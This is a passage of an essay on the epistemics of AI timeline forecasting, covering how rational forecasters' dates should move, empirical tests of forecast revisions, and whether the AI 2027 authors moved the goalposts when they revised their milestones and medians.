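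The economist Kenneth Wallis questioned this choice in *Asymmetric Density Forecasts of Inflation and the Bank of England's Fan Chart* (1999). He pointed out that the mode is the best single forecast only if all errors are equally bad, whatever their size, which is hardly true of inflation forecasts. The objection applies at least as well to AI forecasts, where being wrong by twenty years calls for quite different preparations than being wrong by one.

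In practice the Bank's choice caused less confusion, partly because the mode and median of an inflation forecast usually differ by a fraction of a percentage point, so mixing them up does little harm. The Bank also used the same statistic in every report and drew the rest of the distribution around it, so readers could see how the forecast had changed by comparing the modes.

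## How a date should move when the forecaster is updating

A forecaster who always publishes the same statistic will still change the date, because new evidence comes in and time passes without the milestone being reached. Probability theory limits how a rational forecaster's beliefs can move, so we can test a series of revisions for signs of irrationality. But these limits apply to probabilities more than to dates, and AI forecasters mostly publish dates.

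### Today's probability is an average of tomorrow's

Let A be the claim that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be all the different things a forecaster might learn over the next year, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. Then

P(A) = P(A and e₁) + P(A and e₂) + …

= P(e₁) × P(A | e₁) + P(e₂) × P(A | e₂) + …

P(A | e₁), the probability of A given e₁, is the probability a consistent forecaster will hold after learning e₁. The second line is therefore the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is, and today's probability has to equal that average. This rule is called *conservation of expected evidence*. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a *martingale*.

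A forecaster who says 54% today but expects to say 45% on average next year already has a reason to say 45%. But a forecaster can be fairly sure that the probability will fall a little, as long as a small chance of a large rise balances the likely fall.

The rule also limits how often a forecaster should expect a large change of mind. Someone who gives a claim 10% can have at most a one-in-six chance of giving it 60% next year, because a higher chance would raise the average of next year's possible forecasts above 10%.

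The log-normal curve that earlier illustrated Kokotajlo's position has a median wait of 3.5 years from April 2025 and a spread of 0.7. It gives a 21.2% chance of arrival by April 2027 and a 53.9% chance by the end of 2028. If April 2027 comes without the milestone, the forecaster removes the 21.2% and rescales the rest:

(53.9 − 21.2) / (100 − 21.2) = 41.5%.

If the milestone has arrived by then, the probability is 100%. The weighted average of the two is 0.212 × 100% + 0.788 × 41.5% = 53.9%, the forecaster's starting probability. In 2025 they could have predicted that their probability for 2028 would most likely fall by 12 points, without having any reason to lower it in advance.

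### Why the median slips when nothing happens

The median date does not have to obey this rule, because averaging several curves does not average the dates at which they cross 50%.

In the example, the forecaster should think there is a 79% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by April 2027, in which case the median moves from October 2028 to June 2029, a slip of almost nine months. If the milestone has arrived, the date becomes the date of arrival, which would be around the end of August 2026 on average. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an average in mid-November 2028, more than six weeks after the original median, so the forecaster should expect the median to slip slightly on average.

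The mean date, when it exists, does follow the rule. It starts at September 2029 and moves to July 2030 if nothing has arrived by April 2027, but the average over both outcomes, arrival by April 2027 or no arrival by then, is still September 2029.

The shape of the distribution determines how fast the median slips. The table compares the log-normal forecast with one in which the chance of arrival is about 18% every year, however long the wait has lasted. Both start with a median of October 2028.

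| Nothing has arrived by | Log-normal: median | Log-normal: chance by end of 2028 | Constant chance: median | Constant chance: chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | October 2028 | 53.9% | October 2028 | 52.4% |
| April 2026 | November 2028 | 52.2% | October 2029 | 42.0% |
| April 2027 | June 2029 | 41.5% | October 2030 | 29.3% |
| April 2028 | May 2030 | 21.5% | October 2031 | 13.8% |

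If the chance of arrival stays at 18% a year, the median always stays three and a half years ahead. The old joke that fusion power is always thirty years away would describe a consistent forecaster of this kind. A forecaster who uses 18% may still be wrong about that figure. If it were right, there would be only a 14% chance of going ten years without an arrival, so ten such years should make the forecaster doubt it.

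A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance of arrival should move their date later by more than a year for each year that passes without an arrival. Suppose that in 2025 they think the chance is equally likely to be 30% or 6% a year, which gives a median wait of about four years. After five years without an arrival, they should think the lower figure is more than four times as likely as the higher one, and their median wait is now about eight years. Their median date has moved from about 2029 to about 2038, and the change is a legitimate update.

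All of these figures assume that the only news is that the milestone has not arrived. Forecasters also see benchmarks, revenue and new models. If those show AI progressing as expected towards a milestone that was expected to take some years, another year without it is little reason to move the date later. If they show faster progress than expected, the median can move earlier even though the milestone has not arrived.

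### Hope in a fruitless search

People are bad at this kind of reasoning. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), Falk, Lipson and Konold asked students to imagine searching a desk with eight drawers for a letter. There was an 80% chance that the letter was in the desk, and it was equally likely to be in any of the drawers. The students had to say how the probability changed as they opened one empty drawer after another. An equivalent problem was about a late-night bus that might have stopped running.

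If the starting probability is L and i of n drawers have turned out empty, then

- the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is L(n − i) / (n − iL);
- the chance that it is in the next drawer is L / (n − iL).

After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

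Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. About two-thirds of the answers assumed that one of the two probabilities stayed fixed. One student who answered 80% throughout wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues thought such students treated the probability as a property of the desk, when it was a measure of what they knew.

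The researchers then rewrote the desk problem with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see where the missing 20% was. A third of a new group of 54 solved it. None of them then solved the bus problem, which needs the same reasoning.

The date in an AI forecast can move later even as the chance of arrival within the next year rises. In the log-normal example, if nothing arrives between April 2025 and April 2027, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 54% to 41.5%, while the chance of arrival within the next twelve months rises from 4% to 25%. A forecaster who says in 2027 that the date has slipped and that the matter has become more urgent is therefore still following their original curve, though they may sound evasive.

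### Three ways to test revisions

If a slipping date can be rational, we need another way to recognise a forecaster who is updating badly. The simplest is to check whether past revisions predict later ones. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), called a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions. A forecaster who tends to follow one increase with another could have foreseen the second and should have made it at once. In 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, revisions were positively correlated with earlier ones, which means the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too slowly.

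Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. They also found that the forecasters were slow to incorporate news, as one would expect if they disliked making large, sudden changes, perhaps to protect their reputations.

This test is hard to apply to AI timelines because AGI forecasts have not resolved, whereas economic forecasts resolve every year. In the table above, the log-normal forecaster lowers the probability for 2028 three times in a row. Those falls are correlated only because the table leaves out the futures in which the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. Anyone testing AGI forecasts today can only use series without that jump, so runs of later dates will be common even among good forecasters.

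Another test compares how much a forecaster's probability has moved with how much they have learned. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measured movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked. If p is today's probability and q is the next one, the martingale rule says that q averages p, and so

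E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)].

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. In the log-normal example, both are about 0.057 between April 2025 and April 2027. A forecaster who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% accumulates movement without becoming any more certain, and over many questions this shows up as more movement than fall in uncertainty.

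Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. People who moved too much in one half of a year tended to do so in the other half, so this seems to be a lasting habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much.

The third approach is to look at which habits of revision are associated with accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters who answered 481 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one; always saying 50% scores 0.5. Forecasters who made frequent,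 small updates scored 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made rare, large ones. The other two combinations fell in between.

People in the study who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so the study doesn't support advising forecasters to revise in small steps. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every update shrunk by up to 30%, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved accuracy by 0.3%, and about two-thirds of forecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved further. Frequent updating itself seemed to help, since frequent updaters started out no better than others and finished well ahead.

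The forecasters in this tournament would have done slightly better with larger updates, yet Atanasov and colleagues also found that the forecasters' probabilities moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a likely explanation. It found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who does both could change their forecast too much after minor news and too little after important news.

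Most of the tournament questions lasted a few months and concerned events that often develop gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in fields where large shifts are much more common, such as clinical trials, where most of the information comes from a few announcements. AI forecasting in 2026 looks more like clinical trials, because the evidence often comes from a single evaluation report or new model. A good AI forecaster will therefore probably make some large revisions.

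### What the AI 2027 authors' revisions can show

Time passing without AGI explains hardly any of the delay in Kokotajlo's dates during 2025. On the log-normal curve, nine months without AGI move the median about two weeks later, because the forecaster had given only a 1.4% chance of arrival in those months. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later. Nearly all of that shift must come from other evidence, better analysis or error.

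The directions of the revisions somewhat resemble those of Nordhaus's sluggish forecasters. Up to November 2026, counting only actual changes for whichever milestone the group was reporting, Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. In eight of the ten consecutive pairs, both revisions went the same way. If each direction were an independent coin toss, eight or more matches would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland's revisions matched in seven of nine pairs, and seven or more matches would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

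The coin toss is a poor benchmark, though, because a median should drift later while AGI hasn't arrived, so we should expect some run of later dates. The runs of earlier dates are harder to explain, since the continued absence of AGI should have pushed the two men's dates later. They may have been slow to accept how fast AI was improving. But a forecaster who updates correctly can also produce such a run. If the truth is far from their starting point, most of the evidence will push them in the same direction, and the path will look predictable in hindsight.

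The forecasters' reasons for revising are more informative than the direction in which they moved. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland had once discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for believing in them. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He does not fully remember why, but attributes it at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. He could have predicted this revision. Anyone who joins a group knowing what its members think should adjust for their opinions immediately, then move further only after hearing an unexpected argument or fact. His next move, to 2032 in December 2024, is easier to defend, because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates and AI systems scored higher on RE-Bench than he had expected.

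Once a forecaster has allowed for a model's errors, those that remain should not have a predictable direction either. Lifland usually set his coding dates later than his models did. That worked in 2025, but it would have made his forecast less accurate in 2026, when the model's predicted progress turned out to be too slow.

Augenblick and Rabin's test is of little use on this record because it requires probabilities, and the two forecasters mostly published medians. Even mean dates would be of little use without a measure of the forecaster's uncertainty each time, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely for some rational forecaster.

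Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was 40% in April 2025, 20% in January 2026 and 60% in November 2026. The first figure is a reasonable reading of what he said, and the other two are guesses for illustration. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the fall from 60% to zero adds 0.36, for a total of 0.56. For a rational forecaster who starts at 40%, total movement should average 0.24, so 0.56 is high.

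The total movement is far too low to rule out rational updating. Augenblick and Rabin proved only that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.1, though their calculations suggest that the true threshold is closer to 1.3. Reaching even 1.3 would take nine swings between 30% and 70%. No single series can fail the test by moving too little. Readers who find the date changes in the AI 2027 forecasts suspicious may be right, but they cannot show it from the dates alone.

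### The surprise of November 2026

Surprises are better evidence of a forecaster's calibration than revisions are. In August 2026, for example, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's report implied in November.

It would be too generous to put this result down to bad luck, because the speed-up from AI is the central quantity in the group's model and the forecast was less than three months old. Still, well-calibrated forecasters do see 4% events about once in 25 such predictions, and the model produces many numbers, so people will naturally notice the ones that turn out badly.

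Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the surprise should count. Suppose someone thought in August that there was a one-in-four chance that the model's design made it too slow, and that a model without this fault would have given the November result a 25% chance, compared with the actual model's 4%. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 3. The result is 25/4 times as likely if there is a fault, so the odds become about 2 to 1. These inputs are invented, but most reasonable ones would also suggest that the model probably had a fault. Lifland and colleagues reached the same conclusion and looked for the fault.

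The same reasoning should raise doubts about the measurement, because the model made METR's central estimate much less likely than the lower end of METR's range. Keeping only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 takes that estimate at face value. A fuller calculation would also have kept futures with a smaller speed-up, weighted by how likely METR was to have overestimated it, and would probably have given a somewhat later date.

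The case for a date in 2027 rests only partly on METR's number. Lifland and colleagues also extended a graph, published by Anthropic, of how far AI had automated the company's research and development tasks, and got late 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This method assumes no further speed-up from automation, but it depends on Anthropic's description of its own work.

A 4% surprise is also a reason to widen a forecast. If the model's range was too narrow in August, a new forecast based partly on the same model may also be too narrow. The group's range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 leaves a lot of room for error, but its statement that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive within a particular calendar year leaves less. The evidence for that statement was only days old.

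### Most other forecasters were too slow

Many others also underestimated AI during 2026, as the group had. In October, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of AI progress with people's predictions. He found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little.

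| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
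| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The worst misses were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, found by its AI agents.

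This is strong evidence that forecasters as a group expected too little, but the misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or give way to the older, slower one, and that he often forecast something halfway between. A halfway forecast is sensible for someone who thinks the two equally likely, but it will be wrong whichever trend continues. The faster trend continued, which made a set of forecasts too low for the same reason. Ten misses of this kind may amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

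Todd also admits that he mistakenly treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step. On the curve that such scores tend to follow, it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says that he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

The forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. So the record supports earlier dates more strongly for milestones defined by what AI can do in mathematics and software than for those defined by how much of the economy it has taken over. The record also makes AI 2027 look better than it did at the end of 2025. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, citing the group's own estimate that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

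The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast over about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI that matched the best experts in every field by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. His reasons were AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, especially mathematics, and what that progress implied for AI research.

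A change this large can be rational. If Patel had given superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance at the start of the year, he should have allowed up to a one-in-three chance that he would be at 60% or higher by the end of it. He did not publish probabilities for both dates, so nobody can check his change against that limit. But he published his old view, his new view and the evidence that changed his mind, so readers can judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

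Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report about Anthropic, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for working with him on parts of the research and writing. His new view is therefore not independent confirmation of theirs. If METR overestimated the acceleration, both forecasts are too early for the same reason.

Other people saw the same developments that autumn and gave later dates. In a discussion published on 27 November, which Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

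Whether the explosion happens before 2029 will only partly settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. An explosion by then is at least 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, while no explosion by then is at least 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. If there is no explosion and the ratio is only 1.6, someone who now thinks the two men equally likely to be right would end 2028 giving Erdil about a 62% chance of being right.

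## What counts as moving the goalposts

The rules for updating work only while the claim being forecast stays the same. A forecaster who moves the goalposts changes the claim, and can do so without changing the date.

Someone moves the goalposts when a result that would count against their claim arrives, or begins to look likely, and they change the claim or the test so that the result no longer counts, while presenting the new claim as the one they made before. A forecaster who says "I was wrong about 2027, and my new forecast is 2030" hasn't done this, because they have accepted the miss and made a second claim.

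Critics use the phrase for at least four acts:

- The forecaster changes the milestone. They predict AI that can do any office job by 2028, and in 2028 they point to AI that can do any programming job.
- The forecaster changes the summary statistic. They become known for a most likely year of 2027, and when 2027 looks doubtful they cite a median of 2029.
- The forecaster restates the old claim as weaker than it was. "I expect this by 2028" turns into "I said 2028 was possible."
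- The forecaster extends the deadline for a test they have already failed. 2028 passes, they name 2031, and they never count 2028 as a miss.

AI 2027 has not yet missed the deadline for its main milestones, because 2027 has not begun. The later dates given in 2025 came about two years before that deadline, so they did not extend a failed one. Readers should still score the April 2025 forecast at the end of 2027, because a new forecast does not cancel it.

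### Just off on timing

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what experts do after a deadline passes. He collected forecasts from hundreds of them on questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada and what would become of the Soviet Union, and went back to them once the outcomes were known. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he catalogued the defences of those who had been wrong. Some said they were "just off on timing", meaning that the event had not happened yet but still would. Others said that it had nearly happened, or that an outside shock had prevented it.

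Tetlock asked experts beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. From these estimates he could calculate how much a wrong forecast should change their confidence in their view. Experts whose forecasts were wrong changed their confidence much less than their own estimates implied they should.

The defence that a forecast was "right except for the timing" is sometimes true. Someone who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse by 1990 was out by about a year, and understood the country better than most. But that forecast had plenty of content besides its date. A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone has very little, so getting the date wrong means getting nearly all of it wrong. AI 2027 is a partial exception because it also predicts an order of events. A defender can fairly say that events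 are following that order more slowly, as long as they accept that the pace was part of the prediction.

In a 1970 essay, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell an honest repair from an excuse. He argued that scientists routinely protect a central theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, and that this is reasonable if the adjusted theory predicts something new but *ad hoc* if it only explains away the failure. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where the planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its orbit, but never found it. Both proposals could have looked like excuses at first, but both predicted a planet that observers could look for.

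A later date for AGI is ad hoc if it comes with only an assurance that AGI is still on its way. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt model of December 2025 did better because it gave probabilities for how much AI would be speeding up research during 2026, so it could fail within a year. It did badly in November 2026, when METR's estimate implied a much larger speed-up than the model had predicted. By Lakatos's standard, the December revision was a legitimate repair, though not a very successful one.

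### The tone that seems to rise forever

One version of the critics' case came from inside the community that worries about AI. Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (June 2025) compared talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound made of several notes an octave apart that rise together. Each note fades out near the top while a new one fades in at the bottom, so the pitch seems to keep rising but never ends up any higher. Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that timelines had turned out a little longer, but that AGI really was about to arrive.

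Combined with the more common complaint about slipping dates, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who ask others to change their lives because of a forecast should be able to say what would show it to be wrong.
2. Warnings about AI have sounded urgent for a long time, while the expected date has stayed a few years ahead.
3. Every revision has a plausible reason of its own, so no single revision makes anyone question the general outlook.
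4. A community that was frightened for reasons unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern, because real problems with AI would always give it something to attach the fear to.
5. The forecasters' own sense that each revision is justified therefore cannot show which kind of community they belong to. Only a result named in advance can.

Valentine proposed that if January 2028 felt basically like mid-2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine likened this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give the instruction early because, once the price is falling, they can usually find a reason to wait.

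The first and last premises seem right, but the second is true only of some periods. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from about 52 years away in 2018 to four and a half years away in December 2022. Over the next three years it behaved as the critics describe, and in January 2026 it was still almost five years away. During 2026 it came closer again.

Premise four is the weakest. Valentine suggested that early childhood trauma might make some people see the world as a horror, but was unsure whether this was happening. In the comments, Valentine asked what people could observe by 2028 that would reveal such a distortion. Valentine suggested one possible sign, that AGI would on average keep turning out to be further off than the consensus, but thought this a slow and noisy way to detect the problem. The early results point the other way, as Todd found in October 2026 that most forecasters had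 expected too little progress over the previous 18 months.

Valentine's theory is also hard to refute because it predicts that people who are affected will find new reasons to stay alarmed. Continued alarm in 2028 would therefore count in its favour whether or not the reasons are good. The post concedes that anyone confident in their view of AI could sensibly set the theory aside as hard to falsify. A date for AGI also bears on only part of what Valentine wanted people to reconsider. One commenter pointed out that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence is further away, but very little evidence of how dangerous it will be.

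### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Valentine's post there to object to treating 2028 as the decisive test. He wrote that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that AI 2027 was unusually aggressive. A 2028 test would therefore make no sense for something like 80% of the predictions people had registered, he argued, since most of those people did not expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by then.

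Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a more typical worried forecaster gives it 20%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, which is too small to justify giving up a worldview. If the forecaster had instead said 40%, a fair reading of Kokotajlo's view in April 2025, the factor would be about 1.6.

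But Valentine noticed that the reply leaves readers with a problem. If four-fifths of the predictions will have no real evidence against them by 2028, people may have to live with the alarm for another decade before anyone can say it was misplaced. Habryka himself agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted them, and expected this to cause trouble.

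The solution is to test forecasts before their final dates. One commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider, because growth in computing power will probably slow by around 2030 and progress should slow with it. Another suggested signs that people could check sooner, such as whether AI companies' revenue keeps growing and whether anyone commits to building training systems that draw five gigawatts. These tests are better than a general deadline of 2028 because each follows from a reason for expecting AGI soon. Revenue has kept growing so far, which supports the forecasters.

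For the AI Futures Project, 2028 is now a much fairer test than when Valentine proposed it. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027. If "likely" means 60% and none arrives that year, the odds would shift by a factor of about 2.5 towards a sceptic who had given it a 2% chance.

### Did AI 2027's milestones stay the same?

A forecaster who revises a date honestly should keep the same milestone, report the same statistic and quote the old claim at its original strength. They should give reasons they would have accepted beforehand, be willing to move the date earlier as well as later, and name an outcome that would count as failure. Failing any of these tests makes it harder for others to tell whether the forecast was wrong, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Forecasters sometimes drop a milestone because they defined it badly.

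AI 2027's authors did change their milestones, and in both cases they lowered the bar.

| Milestone | April 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder: thirty times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each thirty times as fast as its best engineer | Automated Coder: working alone, as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI |
| Research | Superhuman AI Researcher: equal to the company's best researchers made thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous | Superhuman AI Researcher: equal to the company's best researchers |

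With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the superhuman coder in December 2031. Anyone who compared the old headline milestone, the superhuman coder, with the new one, the Automated Coder, would therefore have underestimated how far the model's date had slipped by about a year.

The revision still passes this test. The new milestone has a new name, and the AI Futures Project said that its efficiency requirement was weaker. More importantly, the announcement compared the old and new models' forecasts for the old milestone, the superhuman coder, and so reported the full delay.

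They did worse with the researcher milestone, because they weakened the definition and kept the name. The April 2025 definition required thirty times the speed and thirty times the numbers, which is nominally 900 times as much research labour, although a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit what it could achieve. A footnote to the December 2025 announcement explained the change. Eleven months later the milestone became the headline of a post whose title said that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all". That phrase implies a comparison with April 2025, when "Superhuman AI Researcher" meant something much stronger. Moving a forecast back to 2027 should meet the same standard as moving it later, and on this point they fail.

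The long record of AGI medians is harder to judge because the forecasts are for different milestones. Kokotajlo's 2018 figure came from a question about human-machine parity on the forecasting site Metaculus, and his November 2023 figure was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2021 figure was for "transformative AI". The group now uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which its model treats as the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the US. The AI Futures Project gave the source of nearly every figure, so readers need not be misled, but its graph connects the figures with a single line.

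### Did they keep to what they originally claimed?

The authors also changed their headline statistic from a mode to medians, and did not set out both men's past medians until January 2026. They therefore failed this test for nine months, then mostly corrected the problem.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors had medians later than 2027 before that date began to look doubtful, so the more serious accusation, that they invented those medians afterward, is false. Kokotajlo said publicly in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, that his median had moved to 2028, and a footnote on its front page said that the authors' medians were somewhat longer than the scenario. The best evidence comes from a critic. In June 2025, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* said that no author had 2027 as a median, and that the group was arguing only that 2027 was plausible.

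The footnote understated the disagreement, though. "Somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's median, one year later than the scenario, and Lifland's, four years later. The main text of the front page called the scenario a "best guess" and said, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The group gave itself too much credit when it later said it had done its best to make clear that it was never confident in 2027, given what it admitted about the medians in the same post.

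Since then, Kokotajlo and his colleagues have mostly avoided shrinking the claim. Someone asked under Valentine's post whether they had honestly thought the timeline was that short or had picked a date that would scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed it, and that he now put the 50% point at the end of 2028. When he and his colleagues added a paragraph about the mode to the front page in November 2025, they dated it so that readers could tell it wasn't part of the original. On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which sounds a little softer than "predictive accuracy" but means nearly the same thing.

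A plain correction leaves little room for argument, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra has shown. On 14 January 2026, she made predictions about AI progress that year. The next month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. She left the original numbers unchanged and admitted the error in the title.

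### Were the reasons ones they would have accepted beforehand?

Most of the 2026 revisions can be checked against a list Kokotajlo published in December 2025 of things that would move his dates, which included benchmark trends and AI revenue. The list allowed for later dates as well as earlier ones, since revenue growth of twofold or less in 2026 would have made his dates later. He also wanted better data on how much AI speeds up programmers. The April and August 2026 revisions relied heavily on these kinds of evidence. METR's November report is a similar case, since it measured something the group's model had already made predictions about.

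Kokotajlo's impression of a new model is a less clear reason. It led him in April to cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, and he hadn't listed it beforehand. It is hard to say how disappointing a model would have had to be for him to raise the figure instead. A forecaster who can reset a parameter by impression can reach almost any date. But Kokotajlo announced the change and its size, so readers can undo it.

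The December list also contains an example of slow updating, which is a different mistake from changing the claim. Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his dates earlier when he returned to the question in one to three months. Someone who expects to revise a forecast in a particular direction should usually make part of that revision now.

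Kokotajlo and colleagues appear to pass easily the test of moving earlier as well as later. Their April 2026 post carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and they have moved earlier twice more since. But an earlier date does them very little harm, because it brings them back towards the year that made them famous. Their moves to later dates in 2025 earned them mocking headlines, so those revisions are better evidence of their honesty. For a sceptic, moving earlier would be the better evidence.

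### What would have counted as failure?

In April 2025, AI 2027 said that concrete predictions would make it possible "to evaluate years later who was right". It made many such predictions for the years before 2027, and its authors later graded them and reported a poor result. The main claim is harder to test. If a forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year but gives it only about a 20% chance, then the year passing without the predicted event proves almost nothing. The authors could have fixed this by printing on the front page each author's probability that it would happen by the end of 2027.

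The response to AI 2027's misses is more encouraging, though it also shows how forecasters can be tempted to move the goalposts. The biggest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by a survey. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* questioned whether another measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more salient to the forecasters than it had a year before. It also suggested that the prediction about company security might look better if it covered only the theft of model weights. Both points may well be right, but forecasters seldom look for flaws in a measure that has come out in their favour. This doesn't count as moving the goalposts because the update still described the survey result as the biggest predictive error and still declined to credit the companies with the predicted level of security.

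By November 2026 the group had a forecast that could clearly go wrong. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has substantially slowed development, something the group called likely will not have happened.

### Keeping the year and loosening the definition

A forecaster can also move the goalposts without changing the date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of it by 2028. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010 in 1988, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. The AI Futures Project thinks all three look good compared with their contemporaries, but Kurzweil and Legg get more credit for consistency.

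Forecasters deserve credit for keeping a date only if "human-level" still means what it meant when they made the forecast. A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording can matter. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly equivalent, but their dates are 69 years apart. A forecaster could therefore keep the same date for decades by quietly switching to an easier definition whenever the date looked likely to be missed.

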